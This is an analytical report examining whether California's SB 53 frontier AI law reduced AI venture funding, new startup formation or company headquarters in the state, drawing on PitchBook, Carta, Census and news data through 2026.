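No one seems to have published a 2026 figure for AI funding in California alone, but PitchBook's totals set a minimum. US companies outside AI raised about $57 billion in the first half of the year. Even in the unrealistic case that all of it went to the Bay Area and Los Angeles, those two regions would still have raised $275 billion for AI, or 77% of the national AI total of $355.9 billion. If they took half of the non-AI money, their AI share would be about 85%. California's share of AI funding therefore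 either held roughly steady after the law or rose. The comparison with 2025 is loose because Crunchbase and PitchBook define AI companies differently.

The Los Angeles Times story says that 86 cents of every venture dollar went to AI. That matches the national share for the first half of the year, so it is probably not a separate measurement for California.

### How one round changes the result

PitchBook's table for the second quarter of 2026 shows how much the choice of measure matters. Bay Area companies raised $98.6 billion of a US total of about $143.8 billion:

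98.6 ÷ 143.8 = 69%

Anthropic's $65 billion round is in both numbers. Without it, the Bay Area raised $33.6 billion out of $78.8 billion:

(98.6 − 65) ÷ (143.8 − 65) = 43%

By number of deals, the Bay Area had 761 of 3,653:

761 ÷ 3,653 = 21%

All three results are correct for the same region and the same three months. Anthropic's round, one of 761, accounts for 26 percentage points of the Bay Area's share of dollars. It also raises the mean Bay Area deal from about $44 million to about $130 million. Even $44 million is far more than most startups raise. The national median for a Series A round, usually a startup's first large one, was $19.4 million in the first half of the year.

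The $65 billion round also included $15 billion that investors had committed earlier, according to PitchBook and NVCA. Counting only the $50 billion in new money lowers the Bay Area's share from 69% to 65%.

The result for the first quarter is similar. PitchBook's table counts all five of the quarter's giant rounds in the Bay Area. (xAI's $20 billion round must be counted there because every other region's total was smaller.) Without the five rounds, the Bay Area raised about $25.5 billion out of $71.6 billion, which lowers its share from 83% to 36%.

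### Did California's share hold up without the largest companies?

Leaving out five leading fundraisers in each period is a better test than removing giant rounds from 2026 alone, which would bias the comparison against California because 2025 had giant rounds too.

In 2025 the top five were OpenAI, the cloud computing company CoreWeave, xAI, Anthropic and Databricks, which together raised nearly $60 billion, according to NVCA's online summary. If that money is subtracted from both the California and US totals, California's share of the remainder is 50%. The true share was somewhat higher, because CoreWeave is a New Jersey company and its funding should not be subtracted from California's total. In the first half of 2026 the top five were OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Waymo and Databricks, whose largest rounds came to $260.6 billion. Excluding those rounds, the Bay Area and Los Angeles raised 47%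 of the US total. California's full share was higher, because that figure omits San Diego and other cities.

California's share outside the giants was therefore about the same in both periods. The data are too rough to exclude a drop of a few points, but there was no large fall. Almost all of the jump from 60% to about 80% came from five companies. A stricter test would leave out every megadeal in each state. According to NVCA's yearbook, the $105 billion invested in smaller deals in 2025 was more evenly spread across the country than the headline total, so California's share of it was presumably under 60%.

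### What the dollar totals can and cannot show

Dollar totals are most informative about the companies that SB 53 covers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, all on the working list of large frontier developers, raised $237 billion in the first half of 2026, or 57% of all US venture money. (Google, Meta and Microsoft are public companies and don't raise venture capital.) Opponents argued that legal uncertainty would lead investors to pay less for a developer's shares. Anthropic's valuation before new investment rose from $350 billion to $900 billion in three months, just after the law took effect. A rise that large could hide a small discount for regulation, but investors clearly did not avoid the companies with the most duties under the law.

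Some of this money is also weaker evidence of investor confidence than it appears. NVCA describes a loop in which a large cloud company invests billions in an AI developer, which then spends much of the money on that company's computing services. Industry estimates suggest that up to 30% of AI deal value in 2025 involved this kind of arrangement. The cloud company is partly financing its own sales, so its decision to invest may depend little on its view of California's laws.

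The record totals are close to irrelevant for an ordinary startup. US rounds under $100 million raised about $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025 and $51.4 billion in the first half of 2026, a yearly pace of about $103 billion. Their share of US deal value fell from 43.8% in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025 and 12.5% in the first half of 2026 because larger rounds grew so much. Most startups faced a flat market while a few companies raised record amounts. Foley & Lardner's lawyers described this as two venture markets operating at once, and warned that companies outside the leading AI group could still face long searches for money.

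Supporters of SB 53 can't use California's $366 billion in venture funding as proof that its startups are thriving. Small companies across the country faced much the same market, so opponents can't treat a hard year for a small company in San Francisco as evidence that the law did damage.

### Signs of a decline

The most direct evidence of a decline in California is the Bay Area's share of deals. PitchBook's *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025) reports that the region had 22% of US deals in the first three quarters of 2025, its second-highest share in a decade. Its share in the second quarter of 2026 was 21%, about 1.2 points lower, or roughly 43 deals. Late reports or a slightly different definition of the region could account for a difference that small, and a drop from a near-record level would not be surprising anyway. Still, the drop is in the direction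 that SB 53's opponents predicted.

The Bay Area and Los Angeles together had 27% of US deals in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 31.5% for all of California in 2025. Deals elsewhere in the state explain some of that gap, but it is unclear whether they explain all of it. Statewide deal counts for 2026 would help show whether California's share fell.

PitchBook and NVCA also report that the share of deals in the main hubs (the Bay Area, New York, Los Angeles and Boston) "has retreated from recent highs." The hubs had 48.6% of deals in the second quarter of 2026, up slightly from 47.6% in the previous edition, and 87% of the dollars. This is weak evidence about California, since two of the hubs are on the East Coast. If anything, New York seems to have held up better than the Bay Area. The New York metropolitan region had 14% of US deals in the second quarter, and New York State had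 13.3% in 2025, though the two areas are not identical.

California's lead in dollars probably narrowed over the summer as well. The Bay Area and Los Angeles had raised about $332 billion by the end of June, so the state could have added at most about $34 billion by 20 August. If US fundraising continued at an even pace, that would be no more than 60% of the national total for those seven weeks, roughly California's share for 2025 and well below its share for the first half of 2026. The most likely reason is that no California company raised another $65 billion that summer.

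*Rocket fuel* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Seattle-area companies raised a record $3.5 billion in the third quarter while US funding fell 40%, though NVCA's figures imply a drop of about a third. But two of the three companies behind Seattle's record, Stoke Space and Helion, build rockets and fusion reactors, and the whole sum is about a nineteenth of Anthropic's round. Texas, where opponents expected companies to go, had no comparable surge. Austin companies raised $6.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or 1.6% of the US total, and had under 3% of deals in the second quarter.

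There is little evidence that seed funding, which startups raise early on, weakened in California. PitchBook and NVCA found that the median U.S. round grew in every series except seed, but a national median does not show that California's seed total fell. Carta's *Six ways the map of U.S. pre-seed funding shifted* found that pre-seed funding, which comes before seed, rose in the state between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026.

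A clearer shift has occurred among investors. Robbins, in *As AI swallows San Francisco, emerging VCs find refuge* (December 2026), reported that New York had overtaken the Bay Area for the first time in 20 years in the number of funds that newer venture firms finished raising. A fund in New York can still back a startup in San Francisco. Newer firms were also struggling nationwide. NVCA counted 81 first-time funds through September, which put 2026 on course for the lowest number in a decade.

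## Did founders keep starting AI companies in California?

Founders probably started more AI companies in California after SB 53 than before it, though nobody seems to have published a direct count. California startups raised a larger share of the country's earliest-stage money in spring 2026 than a year earlier, but all of that gain came from the Bay Area. The number of US companies raising venture capital for the first time was on pace for a record. California's share of new companies may have slipped slightly even as the number in the state grew.

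### Why new companies are a better test

If SB 53 made California less attractive to AI companies, the effect should appear in where new companies are founded before it appears in total investment. An established AI developer already has offices, staff and customers in California and will raise its next round there almost regardless of the state's laws, while a founder with no employees can easily choose Austin over San Francisco.

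A single very large round can also distort the dollar total for first financings, so a count of companies is safer. In the last quarter of 2025, Project Prometheus, a startup that Jeff Bezos co-founded, raised $6.2 billion in its first venture round. PitchBook-NVCA's *Q4 2025 Venture Monitor* (2026) puts all US first financings that quarter at $12.8 billion, so one company raised nearly half the money.

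Every available measure has a serious flaw. Counts of first financings lag behind founding, so a company that raised its first round in spring 2026 may have started work before Newsom signed the law. State business filings don't identify AI companies, and many startups incorporate in Delaware, whose corporate law investors know well, even if everyone works in San Francisco. Venture data miss founders who never raise venture money, a group that may be growing as AI tools make it cheaper to build a product alone. GamesBeat's *1st half of 2026 breaks VC records*, which reprints much of PitchBook's midyear outlook, notes that 63% of the corporations launched in the second quarter through Stripe Atlas, an online incorporation service, had no co-founders.

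### Pre-seed funding

The earliest money in these data is pre-seed funding, which Carta tracks. Carta sells software that startups use to record who owns their shares. It defines pre-seed as money a company raises before it first sells shares at a set price. Investors mostly use a SAFE (a simple agreement for future equity), which gives them shares in a later round in return for cash now. Some use a convertible note, a loan that turns into shares.

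California startups raised 52% of US pre-seed money on Carta in the second quarter of 2026, up from 42.9% a year earlier. The earlier quarter ended three months before SB 53 was signed, so it is a reasonable baseline.

| Pre-seed money raised | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1.2 billion | $1.5 billion | up about 25% |
| Bay Area | about $770 million (derived) | $1.26 billion | up 64% |
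| Rest of California | about $430 million (derived) | about $240 million (derived) | down by roughly half |
| New York State | $417 million | $242.9 million | down 42% |
| Austin | $43.3 million | $227 million | up 424% |

These percentages don't match Carta's national totals. Carta gives the US total for the second quarter of 2026 as $3.19 billion, and $1.5 billion is only 47% of that. New York's figures show what base Carta must have used:

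417 ÷ 0.148 = $2.82 billion in 2025

242.9 ÷ 0.086 = $2.82 billion in 2026

The 2025 total has the same problem. *State of Pre-Seed* (Shad, 2026) puts it at $3.22 billion, so the state shares leave out roughly 12% of the money in both years. Carta does not explain the gap, but the shares probably exclude startups with no US state on record. An older snapshot of the data is an unlikely cause, because late reports would have left a bigger gap in 2026 than in 2025.

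The gap hardly affects the comparison. Measured against the full totals, California's share still rose by about ten points, from about 37% to 47%. That gain would disappear only if most of the missing money had been in California in 2025 and very little of it in 2026.

The decline outside the Bay Area is a real contrary sign, and it would have been larger without San Diego, where pre-seed funding rose from $11.7 million to $60.1 million. But SB 53 applies equally in Los Angeles and San Francisco, so it doesn't explain well why one region grew while others shrank. Los Angeles was also losing ground before the law was signed. PitchBook and NVCA found that its shares of US venture dollars and deals in 2025 were both the lowest in a decade, and most of that year came before the signing. They attribute the difference between the two regions mainly to AI, because the Bay Area has a denser cluster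 of technology companies, while investment in Los Angeles is spread across fields such as media and entertainment.

### How reliable is the Bay Area's jump?

A 64% rise between two single quarters could be a fluke, but the first quarter of 2026 offers a partial check. DailyCoin's *AI Startups Take Half of Pre-Seed Funding, Miami Breaks Into Top 3* reports Carta's Bay Area figure for that quarter as $776 million. Carta had recorded only $2.3 billion nationally by then, and Shad expected late entries to raise that to about $2.9 billion. If the Bay Area's figure grew in proportion, it would reach about $980 million, which is more than in the second quarter of 2025 but well below the $1.26 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The rise therefore seems real, but the second quarter of 2026 was probably unusually good.

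Older editions of Carta's reports are no use for this comparison. Carta's *State of Pre-Seed Q3 2025* put the national total for that quarter at $965 million. *State of Pre-Seed 2025 in review* (Shad, 2026) gives $10.4 billion for the whole year, an average of $2.6 billion a quarter. Late entries could not plausibly explain a difference that large, so Carta must have changed what it counts. Pre-seed funding barely moved just after Newsom signed SB 53, but comparing the old figure with a 2026 one would make it appear to have tripled.

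Carta's state figures also cover every industry. AI startups took 49% of US pre-seed dollars in the first half of 2026, about the same as in 2025, but Carta doesn't give their share in California. It is presumably higher, given how many AI companies are in the Bay Area.

### More money does not always mean more companies

Nationally, investors put about the same amount of pre-seed money into fewer, larger checks. The number of SAFEs and notes on Carta fell from 14,825 in the second quarter of 2025 to 11,546 a year later, a drop of 22%, while the average size rose 27% to $276,000. The decline began before SB 53 could have caused it. The full-year count for 2025 was already 13% below 2024's.

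California's own count isn't available, but its dollar total allows a rough estimate. If the average check in California grew by 27%, as it did nationally, the number of checks there fell by only about 2%:

1.25 ÷ 1.27 = 0.98

California's count could have fallen as fast as the country's only if its average check had grown by about 60%. That is possible, because investors have been bidding up Bay Area AI startups, but it would differ greatly from the national trend.

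The number of checks also doesn't measure the number of companies. About 3,000 companies raised money in the second quarter, averaging nearly four checks each. If a founder takes two large checks instead of four small ones, the number of checks halves but the number of companies stays the same.

Dollar shares also exaggerate how many of the country's new companies are in the Bay Area. The region had about 45% of the pre-seed money in Carta's state breakdown for the second quarter of 2026. But Carta's *Silicon Valley Stays Dominant but Ecosystems Are Rising* counted only SAFE rounds under $2 million, in data going back to early 2024, and put the Bay Area's share at 18%. Crunchbase's review of 2025 seed funding similarly found that founders still create two-thirds of funded US startups outside the region. A few larger rounds could therefore hide a fall in the number of small Bay Area startups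 in the pre-seed totals.

### First financings

PitchBook's national count of first financings comes closer to measuring company formation. PitchBook-NVCA's *Q2 2026 Venture Monitor* (2026) estimates that 5,674 US companies raised their first venture round in the first half of 2026, and says the year was on pace to exceed 10,000, which would be a record.

That estimate may be too high. In the June outlook that GamesBeat reprinted, PitchBook expected just over 7,000 first financings for the whole year, more than 1,300 above the previous record. That record was therefore below about 5,700 for a full year, almost the same as the new estimate for six months. The new estimate also implies that first financings made up 59% of the half-year's estimated 9,646 deals, compared with about 36% at the pace expected in June. PitchBook may have changed its method between the two publications. The year is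 on course for a record by either figure, but the lower one is safer to use.

PitchBook doesn't report how many of these companies are in California, but national growth is large enough that the state's number is unlikely to fall. At 7,000, the 2026 total would be at least 23% above that of any earlier year, so California's number would drop only if its share shrank by nearly a fifth. The closest evidence is the Bay Area and Los Angeles's combined share of all US venture deals, which fell much less, from 28.6% in 2025 to 27.1% in the second quarter of 2026, or about 5% in relative terms.

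Deals at the earliest stages shifted a little more. The four main hubs had 46.0% of pre-seed and seed deals in PitchBook and NVCA's report for the end of 2025 and 42.9% in their report six months later. If California's share of first financings fell by the same proportion, about 7%, the state would still have roughly 14% more first financings than in the previous record year. But opponents predicted that its share would fall, and the data are too limited to rule that out.

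The boom in new companies also began before SB 53. According to PitchBook's outlook, there were only 200 fewer first financings in the first three quarters of 2025 than in the same period of 2021, then the record year. PitchBook expected a busy 2026 because AI had made companies cheaper to build and large venture firms were making more seed and Series A investments. Neither reason has much to do with state law. In June, PitchBook judged that venture activity had been "unencumbered by the rising political challenges to AI."

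One of those large firms is Andreessen Horowitz, which had warned that SB 1047 would drive startups out of the state. It made more than 300 seed and Series A investments between the start of 2024 and 7 November 2025, or about 14 a month. In 2026 it had made 74 seed, Series A and Series B investments by 11 June, also about 14 a month. These figures show no sign of a sharp drop in the firm's investing, though it may have slowed slightly at the earliest stages, since the 2026 count includes Series B. PitchBook does not give the startups' locations.

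### Business applications

Census Bureau data show no drop in new businesses around the time the law took effect, but they are weak evidence about AI. The bureau counts applications for federal employer tax numbers. This count does not depend on where a company incorporates, so it partly avoids the Delaware problem. The most relevant series covers applicants that give a date for paying their first wages, a sign that they intend to hire.

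The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Applications with Planned Wages* (2026) lists 4,526 applications in California for businesses that planned to pay wages in September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53. The monthly number was between 4,584 and 4,642 for the rest of the year and rose to 5,042 in January 2026, when the law took effect. These figures are seasonally adjusted, so the usual rush of January filings should not explain the increase.

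The 9% jump in January is not good evidence of an effect from SB 53, because the series covers every industry, and a few hundred AI startups would barely register among thousands of restaurants, clinics and building firms. The series would show a severe statewide collapse, but not a chilling effect limited to AI. That same month, the U.S. Census Bureau (2026) also removed internet-sales businesses from its wider series of likely employers and revised the whole history to match, so older downloads can mislead.

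### What founders gain by starting in San Francisco

Investors value young software companies far more highly in San Francisco than in most other places. Carta's *In seed-stage software valuations, SF and NYC are pulling away* found a median seed-stage valuation of $12.7 million outside the Bay Area and New York. The median was 1.9 times as high in New York and 2.6 times as high, or about $33 million, in San Francisco.

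Suppose a founder raises $3 million, the national median for a seed round in the first half of 2026, and these valuations exclude the new money. The founder would give up about 8% of the company in San Francisco and 19% outside the two hubs:

3 ÷ (33 + 3) = 8%

3 ÷ (12.7 + 3) = 19%

A founder probably couldn't gain the whole difference by moving, since San Francisco attracts companies that would be valued highly anywhere. But even a fraction of it would outweigh the cost of a law that places no duties on most startups. PitchBook and NVCA add that people who can build the most advanced AI are scarce and clustered on the West Coast, particularly in the Bay Area, which gives founders who need to hire them another reason to be there.

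### Austin and other hubs

Austin is the best evidence for the view that founders are choosing Texas instead. Its pre-seed total rose more than fivefold in a year, so that it ranked third among US metropolitan areas, and Texas overtook New York to rank second among states. PitchBook and NVCA counted 75 venture deals of all stages in Austin in the last quarter of 2025 and 100 in the second quarter of 2026, an increase of a third. The Bay Area's count rose 4% over the same period, from 732 to 761.

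However, Austin's 25 additional deals equal only about 3% of the Bay Area's deals, so the shift would be small even if all of them had gone to startups that would otherwise have been in the Bay Area. The pre-seed increase of $184 million is more impressive, but Carta doesn't report how many companies raised it, and a few very large rounds could account for much of it. Rankings below the top two also change quickly. Miami was third in the first quarter of 2026, with $159 million, and Austin replaced it the next quarter.

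Carta describes a surge of investment in Austin but doesn't explain it or mention California's AI law. It groups Texas with Florida, Georgia, North Carolina, Tennessee and Virginia, and the six states' combined share of pre-seed money rose only from about 16% to 18%. On a base of $2.82 billion, that is a gain of roughly $56 million, less than a third of Austin's gain, so the rest of the group must have raised about $130 million less than a year earlier. Houston, which had ranked seventh in the country, dropped out of the top 15. Money within the South was concentrating in Austin, much as California's was in the Bay Area.

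California is also an unlikely source of Austin's gains, because its own share rose by nine points. The large losses were in the Northeast, where the combined share of five states fell from 27.4% to 18%. New York accounted for most of that decline, but the shares of Massachusetts and Pennsylvania also fell.

AI investment was spreading to other cities before the law. Three weeks before the signing, *VCs Outside of SF Are Also Deeply In Love With AI* (Walker, 2025) reported that AI's share of startup investment had risen significantly across the major regions outside the Bay Area. Austin finished 2025 with the fifth-highest AI funding of any metropolitan area, at 3.3% of the national total, according to Carta's *Ranking the top startup ecosystems of 2025*. Some founders may still have chosen Austin because they disliked California's approach to AI, but funding totals don't show why founders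 chose a city. The totals also leave out established companies that moved to Austin, which are a separate question.

### New venture funds

Newer venture firms finished raising more funds in New York than in the Bay Area in 2026. These firms often back companies at the earliest stages, so if they were leaving San Francisco because of AI regulation, startups might eventually follow.

The reported reasons are about competition for money. The headline on Robbins' article presents New York as a refuge for these firms while AI "swallows" San Francisco. Five large firms received 73.1% of the new money that pension funds, endowments and other backers committed to venture funds in the first quarter of 2026, according to PitchBook-NVCA's *Q1 2026 Venture Monitor* (2026). Large firms also increasingly compete for seed deals. General Catalyst, Lightspeed and Sequoia, which all run very large funds,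 had made a combined 104 seed, Series A and Series B investments by mid-June.

Two New York managers interviewed in PitchBook and NVCA's second-quarter report gave similar explanations. Rick Zullo of Equal Ventures said the market was the most divided he had seen, with fashionable managers raising money very quickly while others struggle even with good returns on paper. Nisha Dua of BBG Ventures said newer firms could still do well by investing outside the areas that are getting most of the capital. That would make New York a natural base for some of them, given its large finance, retail and insurance industries. Neither manager mentioned California's laws.

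Raising a new fund was hard nationwide before SB 53 took effect. Carta's *In a slow fundraising environment, investors spy an opportunity for emerging managers* reports that the number of new venture funds fell 41% in 2025, mainly because few startups had gone public or found buyers, which left investors with little cash to put into new funds. Fundraising recovered somewhat in early 2026. Walker (2026), in *Emerging VC Funds Rose 34 Percent in Q1 2026*, counted 78 US funds of $10 million to $100 million in the first quarter, 34% more than a year earlier.

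New York would also be an odd choice for anyone trying to escape AI regulation, because it has passed its own frontier AI law. Although New York gained in new funds, its startups' share of pre-seed money fell from 14.8% to 8.6% in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

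## Did any AI companies leave California?

No AI company appears to have left California because of SB 53. Five of the six companies on the working list of large frontier developers had their headquarters in the state when Newsom signed the law, and none of the five has moved its AI business out. The sixth, Microsoft, is based in Washington State. xAI now belongs to a Texas company, SpaceX, but its headquarters and engineers are still in Palo Alto. Several billionaires did leave, and news reports link their moves to a proposed wealth tax that voters rejected in November 2026.

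### What counts as leaving?

Headlines about companies leaving California can refer to any of five things:

- A company moves its headquarters. This supports the opponents' prediction if managers and researchers go too, but a company can also change its official address while nearly everyone stays.
- A company reincorporates in another state. This changes which state's law governs disputes between shareholders and managers, and nobody has to move. SpaceX switched its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, according to Fortune (2024), months before it announced that its headquarters would move. OpenAI operates from San Francisco but is incorporated in Delaware, as Fortune (2025) noted.
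- A company moves staff. This is the best evidence of harm, because the state loses jobs and expertise.
- A founder or investor moves house. The state may lose a great deal of income tax, but the company can carry on as before.
- A company opens offices or data centers elsewhere. This is usually just growth. xAI built its data centers around Memphis partly because land and power were available there, according to CoStar News.

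A real relocation may also have nothing to do with SB 53. In April 2025 Cognigy, which makes AI agents for customer service, announced that it would move its headquarters and 50 employees from San Francisco to Plano, Texas, according to 1190 Talk Radio's *AI Startup Ditches California for Pro-Business Texas* (2025). The announcement came five months before SB 53 was signed, although opponents of the bill had predicted this kind of move. heise online's *Missing Link* traces Tesla's earlier departure to a dispute over a factory closure during the pandemic, and says Oracle cited flexible working for its own.

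VCPost's *Texas Dominates Corporate Relocations in 2026 as California Suffers Steep Headquarters Losses* (April 2026) reported that California had the steepest net losses of headquarters of any state. VCPost acknowledged that no government agency keeps a full count of these moves, and the claim is based on company announcements and consultants' reports. It also covers all industries, so it is weak evidence about AI companies.

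### Where are the covered developers based?

| Developer | Headquarters in September 2025 | Headquarters in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | San Francisco | San Francisco |
| Google | Mountain View | Mountain View |
| Meta | Menlo Park | Menlo Park |
| Microsoft | Redmond, Washington | Redmond, Washington |
| OpenAI | San Francisco | San Francisco |
| xAI | Palo Alto | Palo Alto (parent company in Starbase, Texas) |

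Anthropic's staying is the least surprising, since it supported the bill. Microsoft had no California headquarters to move.

*Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (The Straits Times, August 2026) reported that Google was concentrating its AI leadership in Mountain View. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google's AI lab, had moved to California, and some staff in London had left. This is the opposite of what opponents predicted, but it is not an endorsement of the state's laws, because Google moved to compete better with two rivals in San Francisco.

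### Did xAI move to Texas?

xAI is the hardest case, because its owner, Elon Musk, had already moved several companies from California to Texas. He announced in 2024 that SpaceX would go from Hawthorne, near Los Angeles, to Starbase, and the social network X from San Francisco to Austin. According to InnovationMap, he called a new California law the "final straw." That law bars school districts from requiring staff to tell parents when a child's gender identification changes, and has nothing to do with AI.

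xAI itself was growing in California when SB 53 became law. At the end of October 2025, a month after the signing, The Real Deal (2025), a property news site, reported that xAI had leased another 105,000 square feet next to its Palo Alto headquarters. It had more than 250 job openings and was still looking for space. Leases take time to negotiate, so xAI may have chosen the building before Newsom signed. But in December it also applied to renovate nearly 80,000 square feet on the same road, according to The Real Deal (2026). (Some of that may be the newly leased space, so the two figures should not be added.)

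SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect. A list that sorts companies by their parent company's address would therefore show a covered developer moving from California to Texas just when the law's opponents would have expected it.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) contradicts that reading. Filed on 3 June, before the company sold shares to the public, it places the "corporate headquarters for our AI operations" in Palo Alto, under a long-term lease. The engineers who design and train Grok, xAI's main model, work there. The stated reason for the location is the need "to attract and retain top AI research talent." Companies can face lawsuits over false statements in such filings, so this is better evidence than a press release. The office was still there nearly five months later, when *"SpaceXAI Has Gotta Go" Protesters Gather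 Outside of SpaceXAI Headquarters* (Liu and Lindberg, 2026) reported on weekly protests outside it.

Even SpaceX's move to Texas looks incomplete. The filing lists Starbase as the company's main office, but it also lists a phone number with a Los Angeles area code and an address in Hawthorne, California, for the chief financial officer. Musk's companies have 35,000 square feet of offices in downtown Austin, according to The Real Deal's *Musk’s companies prep $5M Seaholm office renovation* (2026). xAI added three times as much space in Palo Alto with one lease.

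xAI's location now depends almost entirely on the definition. Its parent is in Texas and its data centers are in Tennessee and Mississippi. Its holding company appears in Nevada's public records, which list SpaceX as managing member, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Merges SpaceX and xAI in Deal Valued at $1.25 Trillion*. The people who build the models are in California.

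### Did OpenAI consider leaving?

OpenAI's leaders reportedly discussed leaving California over the company's restructuring, not over SB 53. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and wanted to turn its business arm into a more conventional for-profit company. State officials and advocacy groups resisted, which put $19 billion in funding at risk. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* reports that the leaders talked about leaving if the state put regulatory obstacles in the way. A spokesperson said OpenAI had no concrete plans to move.

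The dispute ended on 27 October 2025, four weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, when OpenAI and the California Attorney General signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The Attorney General agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit's headquarters in California and to put the new for-profit company's headquarters there too. The nonprofit must also give the Attorney General at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to moving either headquarters out of the state.

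This commitment is subject to the duties that OpenAI's directors owe under Delaware law, and the relocation clause requires notice but not permission. Still, neither side can end the agreement alone. Under the agreement, OpenAI will also continue to increase its hiring and office space in California, though no targets are set.

Leaving might not have helped OpenAI with the restructuring. According to the agreement, the Attorney General's powers over charities extend to out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California.

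OpenAI's promise to stay in California, made weeks after SB 53 became law, is modest evidence that the company found the law tolerable. But OpenAI badly wanted its restructuring, and might have accepted a fairly burdensome AI law to get it.

### Which other companies moved?

Few AI companies outside the working list reportedly left California between September 2025 and December 2026, and none of the companies described below complained about SB 53 when they moved.

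The closest match is Dynatomics, a startup backed by Google co-founder Larry Page that develops AI tools for designing and manufacturing aircraft. On 30 December 2025 Page filed papers changing the company's address to Keller, Texas. At the same time he expanded in California by leasing 73,400 square feet of research space in Palo Alto, according to The Real Deal's *Larry Page plots Texas HQ for AI startup* (2026). The article concluded that the engineers would probably stay and that Page's recent moves seemed to be about tax.

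Doodle Labs, which makes communications equipment for drones, left Los Angeles for Texas in 2026. The potential for field tests there attracted the company, according to *Doodle Labs Exits L.A.* (Luo, 2026). Doodle Labs is at most a peripheral part of the AI industry. Peter Thiel moved his investment firm, Thiel Capital, to Miami, a move that heise online links to the wealth tax. Thiel Capital does not develop AI models.

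The data analysis company Palantir announced in February 2026 that it had moved its headquarters to Miami. The company moved from Denver, according to Bloomberg's *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move* (2026), so this move was not a departure from California.

At least one AI company expanded into California. Overland AI, a Seattle company that makes self-driving ground vehicles, opened an office in Burlingame, south of San Francisco, in August 2026. Schlosser (2026) reported in *Seattle’s Overland AI opens Bay Area outpost* that the company wanted access to the region's AI and robotics engineers.

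Small startups can move without any press coverage, and companies don't always give their real reasons, so a few departures over SB 53 may have gone unnoticed. A prominent departure is less likely to have been missed, because the trade groups that fought the law would have had a strong reason to publicize it, and Musk's remarks in 2024 show that a founder can be willing to name the law he objects to.

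### The billionaire tax

The main alternative explanation for departures in this period is Proposition 40, a ballot measure that would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the worldwide wealth of people worth more than $1 billion. The tax would have applied to anyone who was a full-year or part-year California resident as of 1 January 2026, according to *The Net Present Value of the California Billionaire Tax Act* (Jaros and Rauh, 2026).

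SB 53 took effect on the same day, so either measure could explain any rise in departures around the end of 2025. But the two created very different incentives. Proposition 40 taxed people according to where they lived, so a billionaire could avoid it by moving house and leaving the company where it was. SB 53 regulates developers, whose duties don't depend on where their founders live.

The departures mostly look like a response to California's billionaire tax. Tiarsmith (2026) reports in *Larry Page, Sergey Brin, and Peter Thiel All Fled California's Billionaire Tax* that Page, his co-founder Brin and Thiel all left. Google stayed in Mountain View. Lake (2026) calculated in *Larry Page could dodge nearly $15 billion in taxes after leaving California* that Page could have avoided a bill of nearly $15 billion by leaving before the cutoff. Any fine under SB 53 would be tiny by comparison,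 and the developer would pay it, not the founder.

Jaros and Rauh estimate that publicly confirmed departures removed nearly 30% of the wealth that the tax would have reached. That does not mean that 30% of California's billionaires left, because a few people held much of the wealth. The tax's supporters expected it to raise $100 billion, which at 5% implies about $2 trillion in taxable wealth. In July 2026 Forbes put Page's fortune at $257 billion and Brin's at $237 billion:

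(257 + 237) ÷ 2,000 = 25%

Those two men seem to account for most of the loss, though the comparison is rough because the fortunes and the $2 trillion come from different dates.

The tax may also have moved a little company activity. Alphabet, Google's parent, signed a lease in spring 2026 to expand its Miami office from 10,000 square feet to about 45,000. The founders' new homes in the area helped drive that decision, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Google quadruples Miami office space as Larry Page, Sergey Brin flee Calif.* (Herzlich, 2026). A founder's move could plausibly draw jobs out of California later, but so far this amounts to one mid-sized office.

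Other wealthy founders stayed. Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia publicly accepted a possible tax bill of about $8 billion. Palmer Luckey, co-founder of the defense technology company Anduril, opposed the tax but told Fortune that he would stay and fight for the state (Burleigh, 2026, *As Sergey Brin, Larry Page and the ultra-rich flee California*).

Emil Barr, a 23-year-old founder in Ohio, canceled a move to San Francisco partly because of the proposed billionaire tax. *California wants to tax billionaires* (Sataua, 2026) describes him as a millionaire, so he would have owed nothing, but he feared that broader wealth taxes would follow. His case shows that a measure can deter people it doesn't cover. Opponents of SB 53 similarly argued that it could deter exempt startups, but Barr was worried about taxes.

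Voters rejected Proposition 40, the proposed wealth tax, by 52.8% to 47.2% after opponents spent $378 million against it (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*). They also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets. Only another ballot measure can undo the ban (ABC News, 2026, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*). The health workers' union behind the tax says it will try again in 2028, so the threat is smaller but not gone. If AI founders keep leaving at the same rate in 2027, the tax will be a weaker explanation than it was for 2025 and 2026.

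### What would a developer gain by moving?

A developer that moved to Texas and kept serving Californians would gain almost nothing under SB 53, because the law applies wherever a developer is based. The whistleblower rules are a possible exception, since a court might hesitate to apply California employment law to someone who works in Austin. A company with no staff in California might also have a slightly better argument that the state was regulating business beyond its borders. Neither advantage seems large enough to justify moving a research laboratory. None of the six covered developers has stopped serving Californians, which would be a surer way to avoid the law.

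Companies can have much stronger commercial reasons than SB 53 to leave California. The property firm CBRE estimates that a technology company can cut wages by about 15% by moving from San Francisco to Austin, where living costs are lower, according to Invezz's *From Palantir to Tesla* (2026). For a company with a $100 million payroll, that would save $15 million a year, or 15 times the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53. This saving was available before the law, and most leading developers had not moved to get it. SpaceX's filing suggests that they stayed because the researchers are in Silicon Valley.

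### Expansion within California

Several AI companies took more space in California around the time of the signing. The figures come from The Real Deal's reports.

| Company | Space in California | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Databricks | 305,000 square feet leased in Sunnyvale | July 2025, before the signing |
| Snowflake | 30,000-square-foot AI hub opened in Menlo Park | September 2025, the month of the signing |
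| xAI | 105,000 square feet leased in Palo Alto | Reported October 2025, after the signing |
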